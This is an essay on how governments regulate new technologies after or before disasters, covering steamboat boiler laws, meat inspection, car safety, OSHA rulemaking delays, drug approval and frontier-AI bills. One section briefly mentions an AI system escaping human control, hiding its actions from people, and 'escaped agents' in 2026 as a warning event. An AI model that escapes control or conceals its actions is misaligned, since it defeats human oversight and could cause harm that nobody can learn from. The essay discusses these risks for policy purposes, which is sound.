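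The wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in March 1989 fits both accounts. Congress had argued over oil spill liability for more than a decade, partly about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. It passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the spill in Alaska and left the state laws in force. The sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters similarly led Congress to pass drug bills that had stalled.

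### American steamboats, 1824 to 1871

The steamboat industry was the first whose safety the US government regulated closely. Steamboat boilers sometimes burst and scalded or drowned dozens of people at once. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848.

The early steamboat disasters produced no federal safety law. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how a bill died in the House after the Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed some 60 people in 1830, the government paid for experiments on boilers. Another safety bill failed in 1832. Several states passed inspection laws, starting with Alabama in 1826, but these covered only travel within the state and were "virtually ineffective", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future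 Of An Explosion*. Steamboat explosions killed three congressmen and a senator between 1831 and 1838 (Voulgaris, *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*).

On 25 April 1838 the boilers of the Moselle, a steamboat built for speed, exploded just after it left the dock at Cincinnati. Counts of the dead range from 136 to 151. An accident on the Oronoko had killed more than 100 people four days earlier, and one on the Pulaski killed another 100 in June. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act on 7 July, 73 days after the Moselle disaster. Brockmann's *Introduction* reproduces a draft bill that was before the Senate on 9 January. Congress could act so quickly because the Senate had already passed its bill when the Moselle exploded, and the disaster then persuaded the House.

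The Act failed. Mashaw (2008), a legal scholar, explains that it required inspectors to certify boats as seaworthy and boilers as fit for use without defining either standard. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars for the hull and five for the boiler. Few judges knew anything about steam engines, and few inspectors understood both hulls and boilers. Because boats passed through many districts, owners could look for the most lenient inspector, and inspectors who wanted the fees had a reason to be lenient.

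The penalties were no more effective. Captains and engineers whose negligence killed someone could be charged with manslaughter, but juries were unwilling to convict. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and the government later cancelled all or part of the penalty for six of those convicted. The Act also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence in a lawsuit, but many owners had too little money to be worth suing. One rule may even have caused explosions, because it required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which under some conditions could make a boiler burst.

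Better proposals followed over the next few years. In 1840 a Senate committee recommended many of the technical rules that Congress later adopted. *A Bill to amend an act*, introduced in the House in 1844, would have required engineers to have qualifications such as six years' experience. In 1848, after a survey of port officials, the Commissioner of Patents told the Senate that licensing engineers would do more good than any other measure.

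On 28 July 1852 the steamer Henry Clay caught fire near New York, and at least 70 people died. It had been racing another steamer, the Armenia, down the Hudson that day, according to MaritimeQuest's *Daily Event for July 28, 2008* (2008). Congress passed a new Steamboat Act on 30 August, 33 days after the fire, but many of its provisions had been available for 12 years.

The 1852 Act replaced general instructions with measurements. Boilers had to be made of stamped iron plate of a set thickness, and inspectors had to fill them with water and test them at one and a half times their working pressure. Each boiler needed two safety valves, one locked away so that the crew could not tamper with it. Inspectors now received a salary, and they licensed pilots and engineers and could revoke their licences. Nine supervising inspectors, each in charge of a district, met every year to write common rules.

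Nobody was in charge of the nine supervising steamboat inspectors, and a Treasury agent complained in 1855 of a "body with nine heads". On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis. It was legally allowed to carry 376 people but had more than 2,400 aboard, most of them Union soldiers just out of Confederate prison camps. Because the captain was in a hurry, a mechanic had patched its damaged boiler instead of fully repairing it. Some estimates put the deaths at 1,800. Stricter standards would have made little difference, since the boat was already breaking the rules. In 1871 Congress put the Steamboat Inspection Service under a single head in Washington and extended its authority to all privately owned steam vessels. Central control did not guarantee careful inspections. The General Slocum passed inspection about a month before it burned in New York in 1904, killing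 more than 1,000 people.

### Did the 1852 Act save lives?

In 1853 someone who had helped get the Act passed wrote in *The New Steamboat Law*, published in Scientific American, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since the Act took effect that January. Four years later the government reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the figure of 1,571 came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the figure still leaves about 785, two and a half times as many as after the Act.

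Even the toll for 1852 is uncertain. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the Act, while Voulgaris spreads about 700 deaths over the years from 1847 to 1852. Langlois and colleagues used corrected records of boiler explosions on the western rivers, together with estimates of how far people travelled. Multiplying their death rates by the distances gives these totals:

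| Western rivers, boiler explosions only | 1845–1852 | 1853–1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | about 1,190 | about 580 |
| Deaths per million person-miles | 0.099 | 0.028 |

Steamboat travel had become much safer, but it had been getting safer for decades. Explosions per mile travelled fell by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, as boilers improved and better pumps and gauges came into use. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated what would have happened if the earlier trend had continued. Their projection implies about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, but there were 47. They found no effect from the 1838 Act.

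The comparison cannot separate the effect of the 1852 Act from that of other changes at about the same time. The government had printed 10,000 copies of a report on boiler explosions in 1849, and Langlois and colleagues suspect that spreading this knowledge may have done more for safety than the rules did. The benefit also looks smaller over a longer period. Explosions killed 10 people on the western rivers in 1853, but an average of 115 a year from 1858 to 1860. The Act probably saved hundreds of lives by speeding up an improvement already under way. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), which presents regulation as the answer to a failing industry, gives too little credit to the earlier progress.

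### When the industry asks for rules

Steamboat owners did not all oppose the 1852 Act. Owners on the western rivers wanted the government to pay for inspections. Owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption that an explosion was the owner's fault. Some pressed for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have been a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, since an owner who hired only qualified engineers had higher costs than competitors who hired anyone.

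The large meatpackers of Chicago are a better-known example. In the 1880s several European countries banned American pork, saying that it carried parasites, and the packers wanted government inspection that foreign buyers would trust. Congress provided it for exports in the early 1890s. In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel that described filthy conditions in the packing plants, and two investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of what he described. Meat sales fell sharply at home and abroad.

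The packers at first resisted a stricter law, but then they needed one to win back their customers, so they fought over its terms instead. Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have charged them a fee for each animal inspected and made them print the date on canned meat. Their allies in the House removed both requirements. Under the Meat Inspection Act, which Roosevelt signed on 30 June 1906, taxpayers paid for the inspectors, and the big companies got an official stamp for their products. Smaller competitors that sold across state lines had to meet the same sanitary standards with less money to rebuild their plants.

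The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the large packers were among the main supporters of federal inspection. But the law put government inspectors in their plants every working day, with the power to condemn meat. This looks like what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the industry won favours but the public still got safer meat. The packers' support made the law easier to pass and worse in its details, but they would have had much less reason to give it without Sinclair's book. Aviation companies asked for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 without any such scandal, because they expected federal rules to make passengers and investors trust flying.

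### Exposure: car safety in 1966

Car crashes killed nearly 50,000 Americans in 1965, far more than steamboats ever did in a year. But they killed people one or two at a time, so no single crash focused public attention on the problem. Carmakers and many officials blamed drivers. Researchers had shown since the 1940s that a better-designed car could protect people in a crash. A House subcommittee had held hearings on car safety since 1956, but the only federal standards that resulted covered such things as brake fluid, seat belts and the cars the government bought.

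Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. He argued that manufacturers knowingly sold cars with dangerous designs, and his first example was General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life. When this came out, the company's president, James Roche, had to apologise to him at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which had passed both houses without a vote against it. The Act let the federal government set mandatory safety standards for all new cars.

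Nader linked an already familiar number of road deaths to a company's conduct, and General Motors' reaction drew much more attention to the story. Campaigners cannot count on a company to publicize their case in this way. They also need information from inside an industry, which is one reason disclosure rules and whistleblower protections matter.

The results resemble those for steamboats. Deaths per mile driven fell by 8% between 1957 and 1967 and by 39% in the following decade, according to figures in Langlois and colleagues. But the rate had already fallen by about two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957, and the lower speed limits after the 1973 oil crisis also contributed to the later decline.

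### Acting before an accident

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss. US agencies banned most spray cans containing the gases in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Spray cans were easier to regulate because manufacturers had cheap substitutes. Governments did not agree to cut the gases in refrigerators and other products until 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole.

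Britain regulated embryo research without an accident to prompt it. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978, an expert committee recommended a licensing authority in 1984, and Parliament created one in 1990. The law made it a crime to keep a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days or to do research on one without a licence. Many scientists supported it, partly because a bill to ban embryo research had won wide support in Parliament in 1985, and they preferred strict rules to a ban. Atomic energy is a less clear example, because the US Congress put it under government control in 1946, before anyone had built a commercial reactor but after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown its destructive power.

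Early rules can also be bad. In 1865 the British Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead of them with a red flag. Its members were thinking of traction engines that weighed 12 tons or more and frightened horses. Fatal accidents had already happened, but railway and horse-carriage companies also lobbied for the limits. The rules later applied to light motor cars, which Parliament had not foreseen and did not exempt until 1896. Some historians blame the law for Britain's slow start in making cars, although France and Germany had other advantages.

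The Collingridge dilemma is therefore less severe than it sounds. A government that acts early can limit its mistakes by choosing measures that are easy to reverse, as the United States did with spray cans, or by letting a regulator update the details, as Britain did with embryos. By contrast, Parliament wrote the 1865 speed limits into the statute itself, so changing them took another act.

### Is regulation written in blood?

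Starting with a list of safety laws and looking for what happened shortly before each one makes the saying seem true. Statisticians call this error selecting on the outcome. It leaves out the disasters that were not followed by a law, which are needed to judge how much a disaster affects whether governments act.

| | A binding law soon followed | No binding law soon followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Moselle, 1838; Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Aetna, 1824; Helen McGregor, 1830; Eastland, 1915 |
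| **No disaster** | Spray-can ban, 1978; British embryo law, 1990 | Most technologies in most years |

The Eastland, an excursion steamer, rolled over in Chicago in 1915 and killed 812 people. Members of Congress introduced a bill in response, but Voulgaris reports that nearly 20 years passed before it became law.

The steamboat record shows how little the timing of a law can prove about whether an accident prompted it. The figures in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1852, a period in which Congress passed two major safety laws. In 1852 a boiler exploded on those rivers about once every 23 days, so Congress could hardly have passed a law on any date without some recent accident to explain it. Most of the explosions were small, however, and a fairer test would count only the worst.

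A disaster can decide when a law passes, provided that someone has already done most of the work of preparing it. Disasters also influence what a law covers. The 1852 Act covered passenger boats but not freight vessels or tugs, whose boilers could also explode.

### Disasters that nobody can learn from

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that governments have usually adapted to new technology only after a catastrophe, and that this would be too late for an AI system that escapes human control. Its examples include the creation of the Federal Aviation Administration after the 1956 Grand Canyon collision and the financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Because the examples are all responses to disasters, they cannot show that governments are unable to act sooner. But the paper is right about the danger of waiting. Learning from a disaster requires survivors, a working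 government, and some idea of what went wrong. An engineered pandemic might leave too few survivors or too weak a government, and if an AI system hid its actions, people might have no idea what had happened.

A smaller accident might give warning in time. Birkland's definition includes events that only suggest a greater harm, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in July 2026. How much protection such warnings offer depends on how often they lead to a law. Suppose that warning accidents happen once a year on average and an unrecoverable catastrophe once every ten years, both at random:

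- If every warning leads to a law, the chance that a warning comes before the catastrophe is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.
- If only one warning in ten leads to a law, useful warnings are as rare as the catastrophe, and the chance falls to 50%.
- If that law also takes five years to come into force, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe during the wait is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The chance that the law arrives in time is then 50% × 61%, or about 30%.

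The rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI, but the calculation shows where preparation helps. A bill that is already drafted makes it more likely that a warning leads to a law. So does a duty to report incidents, because an accident that a company keeps secret cannot focus anyone's attention. Giving a regulator emergency powers in advance shortens the wait.

The calculation also depends on the first law working. The first federal steamboat law did not work, and boilers exploded about 150 more times on the western rivers before Congress replaced it.

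## How long governments take, and why

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival, or its first known serious harm, and an enforced public rule. Its length depends heavily on the dates one chooses. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, the first recorded American pedestrian death followed in 1899, and in 1908 Ford began selling the Model T, the first car that millions of people could afford. Connecticut passed the first state speed limit for cars in 1901. Congress passed a general car safety law in 1966, and most of the first standards under it took effect in January 1968. The lag was two years if measured from the first recorded death to Connecticut's law, but 82 years if measured from Benz's patent to the date most of the federal standards took effect.

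For safety, the most useful measure is the time from the first serious harm to the first effective law, because people are exposed to a known danger during that time. The table includes only US federal laws. A law counts as effective if it covered the main danger and gave officials the means to enforce it, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Technology | Arrival to first law | First serious harm to first law | First serious harm to first effective law |
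|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1807–1838: 31 years | 1816–1838: 22 years | 1816–1852: 36 years |
| Drugs | 1884–1906: 22 years | 1901–1906: 5 years | 1901–1938: 37 years |
| Cars | 1886–1962: 76 years | 1899–1962: 63 years | 1899–1966: 67 years |
| Aviation | 1903–1926: 23 years | 1908–1926: 18 years | 1908–1926: 18 years |
| Nuclear power | 1942–1946: 4 years | Law in 1946, harm in 1961: 15 years early | Law in 1954, harm in 1961: 7 years early |
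| Frontier AI | 2022 to December 2026: 4 years, no law yet | No agreed date for the harm | No law yet |

The arrival dates mark Robert Fulton's steamboat service, an early synthetic drug called antipyrine, Benz's car patent, the Wright brothers' first flight, the first nuclear reactor and ChatGPT. The harms are all fatal accidents, including a reactor explosion that killed three men in Idaho in 1961.

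The lag in a row can change greatly depending on which law is counted. In 1901 contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis, and a year later Congress required makers of serums and vaccines to hold licences. But until 1938, makers of ordinary drugs could sell them without first showing that they were safe.

Nuclear power is the exception in the table because the government built the first reactors itself. AI looks less neglected if we include other governments. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and California passed a law on frontier developers in 2025, two and three years after ChatGPT was released. No other technology in the table had a general safety law so soon after it arrived.

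### Where the time goes

Somebody first has to notice the harm and connect it to its cause. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the damage that asbestos dust did to workers in 1898, but Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931. Diseases that take decades to appear are especially easy to miss. Legislators then have to act. They can do so within weeks if the proposals are ready, as they were when the steamboat Henry Clay burned in 1852.

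A new law often leaves the details to an agency, which in the United States usually has to publish a proposal and take comments before it issues a final rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, followed 16 rules from four agencies and found that they took about four years on average. The slowest, on the information that drug companies give doctors, took nearly 14 years. Rules from the one financial regulator in the group averaged just over one year, and those from the Food and Drug Administration averaged seven years. Sixteen rules are too few to represent all federal rules.

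Workplace safety rules take longer. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. These standards took an average of seven years and nine months, and more than half of that time passed before OSHA published a proposal. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

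The law explains much of the delay. OSHA must show that each standard is technically possible and affordable in every industry it affects. Its staff usually need an employer's permission to visit a workplace for this research, and a survey of employers takes at least a year to design and get approved. Consulting small businesses adds about eight months. The agency's head typically stays for about three years and often arrives with new priorities.

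Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

Court challenges can force an agency to start over. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent replacement. In 1992 another court threw out new or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants because OSHA had not justified each one separately. Officials told GAO that this decision discouraged them from combining standards again.

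Agencies also need staff to write rules. OSHA normally assigns about five people to a new standard. In the late 1990s it put nearly 50 full-time staff on a rule about injuries from repetitive or awkward movements, and work on other standards stalled. OSHA finished the rule a year after proposing it, and Congress then cancelled it.

People can die while an agency is writing a rule. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, described how federal accident investigators recommended a rule on explosive industrial dust after several fatal accidents. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more people, and the rule was still unfinished. A final rule would not have protected anyone by itself, because inspectors also have to visit workplaces and employers have to expect those visits.

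### Has rulemaking seized up?

Many legal scholars say that American rulemaking has "ossified". They argue that the courts, the White House and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies now take too long to issue rules the public needs. Some therefore want to limit or abolish court review of rules.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) tested the claim on 2,718 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. If rulemaking had ossified in the mid-1970s, as the theory's supporters usually said, the department should have issued fewer rules afterwards and taken much longer to finish each one. Instead, its yearly output rose by more than half. Most rules took less than a year from proposal to final version, and the great majority took less than two. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) covered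 all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also largely rejected the theory.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had started measuring too late in the process. A study of 90 air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the agency spent four years on a rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards. Pierce also said that ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year that are both controversial and expensive, so averaging them with thousands of routine rules hides the problem. To show that the EPA was slow by Congress's standards, he cited a finding that it had met only 17% of 328 deadlines in the Clean Air Act.

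Pierce also makes a weaker argument about court review. A modern car safety agency took almost 20 years to deal with one well-known hazard, whereas the steamboat inspectors of the 1850s faced no court review and, he says, cut explosions by 80% in five years. But that percentage matches the fall in reported deaths, and the earlier death toll came from exaggerated newspaper reports.

The two sides are largely measuring different things: routine rules, which move quickly, and important ones, which are slow. Pierce admitted that nobody had systematically timed the important ones. A later study by the campaign group Public Citizen partly filled that gap. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the study found economically significant rules took about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA, from their first appearance on the government's published agenda. These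 times are well short of the six to eight years that Pierce estimated by applying the EPA's ratio to other agencies, but they leave out some work done before a rule reaches the agenda.

Rules for frontier AI would be controversial and expensive, so the slower figures are the better guide to how long they would take. OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so even these figures do not show a steady slowdown in rulemaking.

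### The pacing problem

The legal scholar Gary Marchant argued in 2011 that technology was speeding up while law was, if anything, slowing down. He said legislatures were deadlocked, agencies had become rigid and courts took years to decide a case. He expected that old rules would govern technologies they no longer fitted, and that some new technologies would have no meaningful oversight. The claim that technology changes faster than law can follow is known as the pacing problem.

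The usual picture is of a race that the law is losing. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected that this treats law and technology as two objects moving along one track, as if someone could measure the distance between them. Technology causes trouble for the law in four more specific ways:

- People can do something new that may need a special rule, as with in vitro fertilisation.
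- Nobody is sure how an existing rule applies. Courts did not know whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person, property or something else.
- An existing rule covers too much or too little. In most places, theft laws did not cover stolen embryos.
- The reason for an old rule disappears.

Most of the time none of these happens. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses gives the example of a Massachusetts court that had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email counted as a signature. Earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams, so the answer was easy.

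Older laws also cover much of the harm people do with AI. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not a chatbot wrote the letter. The serious gap for frontier AI is that no older law specifies what a developer must test before training or using a powerful model, because nobody could do either until recently. Marchant's warning is therefore more convincing for these few decisions than for AI as a whole.

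### Too early or too late

Acting sooner is not always better. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma now named after him, in which governments know too little about a technology's harms early on and find it expensive to change the technology later. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories, workers have jobs in them, and other products depend on the technology.

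Leaded petrol shows how limited evidence can delay a ban at first, and how dependence on a product can delay it later. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the next year lead poisoning killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. A government committee reported in 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer use might reveal harm. By the 1970s the evidence was much stronger, but engines and refineries were designed around lead. The United States did not finish removing it from fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

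The best-known case of acting early and badly is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act. Its walking-pace speed limits were meant for heavy traction engines but later applied to light motor cars too. The act also required a crew of at least three for each vehicle and set fines of up to £10 for drivers who broke the rules. Parliament dropped the red flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front of the vehicle. In 1896 it let light vehicles travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

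The dates suggest that the Act did less damage than critics claim when they blame it for Britain losing its lead in making cars. Steam coaches carried passengers on British roads in the 1830s, but high tolls and competition from the railways had ended most of these services long before 1865. Nobody had a practical petrol car to sell until Benz's patent of 1886, so the Act could have held back such cars for ten years at most. French companies began selling them in about 1890, which gave France a head start of roughly six years.

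Britain then closed much of the gap. By 1913 it was making about 34,000 motor vehicles a year, more than Germany and not far behind France's 45,000. The United States, which had also started later than France, made about 485,000. Market size and production methods evidently mattered more in the long run than starting first. The Act probably did more damage to steam haulage, which it restricted for three decades, but there is no good estimate of that loss.

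Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Bennett Moses adds that early statutes in particular call for caution, because a legislature that is slow to pass a law will also be slow to fix it as the technology changes. But this caution has a drawback, because the need to act becomes more urgent as a technology spreads.

### Two examples from AI

Delays of ordinary length matter more when the technology changes quickly. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task that AI models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for 18 months:

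18 ÷ 3.6 = 5 doublings, and 2⁵ = 32.

The best public models could then handle tasks 32 times as long as when the law passed. Starting from 27 hours, that would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work for a skilled person. The trend may not hold, and success on software tasks is not a direct measure of danger. If the doubling time returned to the seven months that METR estimated in early 2025, the factor would be about 6. Even so, a law that lists specific tests could easily have the wrong ones by the time it takes effect. A duty to test for any dangerous ability that experts recognise at the time of testing would stay useful for longer.

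The second example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) if that computation cost more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that legislators added the cost condition because critics feared that the limit on operations would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper.

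Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029, a fall of about 28% a year. At that rate, the cost would drop below $100 million in less than a year and a half. The law would then no longer cover a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, and the effective threshold would be the number of operations $100 million can buy, which would be about 3.2 × 10²⁶ in 2029.

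Whether this is a flaw depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to follow the few companies at the frontier, a threshold that rises as computing gets cheaper is useful. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help someone make a weapon, it will be no less dangerous in 2029, when it costs less to build and more people can afford to build one. An early version of the bill dealt with this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators had removed that clause by the summer.

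Counting operations had another weakness. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also point out that it is hard to say what counts as training. A regulator would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed runs or the computation a company used to generate its training data.

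### Ways to shorten the lag

An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law. It limits the damage from a bad early rule, but a good rule can also disappear if there is no majority to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004. An AI law with an expiry date would also give companies a reason to wait for it to end instead of investing in compliance. A compulsory review on a fixed date avoids this if the law stays in force until legislators change it.

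Legislators can also let an agency set the thresholds. SB 1047 would have done this only partly. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the $100 million figure would have stayed in the statute, adjusted only for inflation. Delegation helps only if the agency can act quickly, and OSHA often can't. The EPA's powers over hazardous air pollution are a better model. Congress listed the pollutants, now 187, and told the EPA to review its standards at least every eight years. The EPA can require pollution controls without first proving that each substance is dangerous, whereas OSHA must assess the risk of every chemical it wants to limit. Eight years would be far too long for AI, but a shorter fixed timetable with a lighter burden of proof could work.

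Governments act faster still under emergency powers. GAO found that American agencies issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without publishing a proposal first, most often by claiming "good cause" to skip that step. During the 2008 financial crisis, according to Pierce, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve relied on old powers that came with no set procedure and no court review.

Courts may reject an agency's claim that there is an emergency. OSHA can issue a temporary standard at once if workers face "grave danger", but it must replace the standard within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down at least part of five. One of the five would have tightened the limit on asbestos, and OSHA estimated that six months of it would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The court found that estimate too uncertain. An AI regulator would have even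 less evidence about a model that had not yet hurt anyone, so a law that gives it emergency powers should specify what evidence is enough. Such powers can work, at least in one industry that inspectors know well. The agency that oversees mines has a similar power, and it issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012 without facing a lawsuit over any of them.

A regulator can enforce a general duty without first writing a rule for each hazard. American employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA used this duty against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008, although OSHA had no standard on crowds. The duty is least useful against new dangers, because OSHA must prove that the industry already recognised the hazard.

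Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would need to update the threshold less often. Such a law could also cover risks that do not come from any one model, such as poor security against theft or the use of several models together inside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a firm's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight.

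A spending threshold of $1 billion would miss a dangerous model from a company that spends less. As the cost of a given ability falls, more companies will be able to build such models without reaching the threshold. A spending threshold works for supervising a handful of leading developers, but a government worried about specific abilities, such as help with biological weapons, would still need a rule that applies to any model that has them.

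Soft law is the quickest remedy. It consists of codes of conduct, technical standards and official guidance that set expectations without legal penalties. Experts can revise these documents in weeks, but companies can ignore them, and can loosen any they wrote themselves just as quickly. Soft law is most useful when a legislature later makes it binding. In 1970 Congress gave OSHA two years to turn existing industry standards into law without the usual procedures, and the agency adopted them in bulk. Writing as many rules one at a time would have taken decades. But Congress did not require OSHA to update them, and more than 40 years later the vast majority had not changed.

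## Drugs: government approval before sale

American drug companies once did not have to prove anything before selling an ordinary new medicine. Under a 1906 law, the government had to show that something was wrong with a drug already on sale. A 1938 law made companies show officials that a new drug was safe, and a 1962 law made them show that it worked. People who propose "an FDA for AI" usually have this kind of system, called approval regulation, in mind.

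### How the burden of proof moved

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt with purity and labels. The law professor David Cavers explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that even a lethal drug was legal if it had the strength its maker declared and carried no false label. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims about what a drug could cure. Congress banned such claims the next year, but officials had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so anyone who sincerely believed in a useless remedy could keep selling it. The government needed ten years and $75,000 to get tuberculosis claims off the label of a former horse liniment. The producer of Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics who needed insulin, went on trial and won.

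In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and its pharmacist checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Animal tests, or even a search of published research, would have revealed the danger. The liquid killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995). The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed, but its only legal ground for doing so was a false label. Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which means a solution in alcohol.

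The 1938 Act required a company to send the government its safety tests, ingredients and manufacturing methods before it sold a new drug. If officials did not object within 60 days, which they could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug without their explicit approval.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative", in which public outcry over a shocking event pushes politicians to regulate. The history of the 1938 Act fits this narrative only in part. Cavers, who helped write the original bill and admitted that this made him a biased judge, never saw much reason to doubt that some new law would pass. The bill had been before Congress since June 1933, and the Senate had approved versions of it in 1935 and 1937. The public hardly took part. Most newspapers ignored the bill, largely, Cavers thought, because it threatened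 their advertising revenue. Five months after the bill became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it.

Opposition to the bill continued after the deaths. Apple growers disliked federal limits on pesticide residue and wanted courts to have more power to block them. They made so much progress in the House that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 law than accept their clause. Negotiators from the two chambers weakened the clause in June 1938, and the bill passed.

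The safety review, however, came directly from the disaster. Cavers and the other drafters had worked within the old system, in which officials acted only after a violation, and he thought Congress would never have accepted a more ambitious system based on licences. He conceded that the deaths might well have happened even if an earlier version of the bill had been law. Senator Royal Copeland, the bill's sponsor, proposed the new-drug clause only after the deaths, and the Senate passed it without debate. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article in the FDA's own magazine, credits the disaster with hastening a stalled bill, though nobody can say by how much. Had the disaster not happened, Congress would probably still have passed a drug law within a few years, but perhaps without the safety review that made this one important.

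*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that lawmakers adopted animal testing in a hurry, when nobody had established how well animals predict harm to people, and that drug development has been stuck with the method ever since.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, but his proposals had little chance of passing until another disaster revived them in 1962. Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But some doctors were giving it to patients as an experimental drug, and 17 American babies were born with defects as a result, according to Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023).

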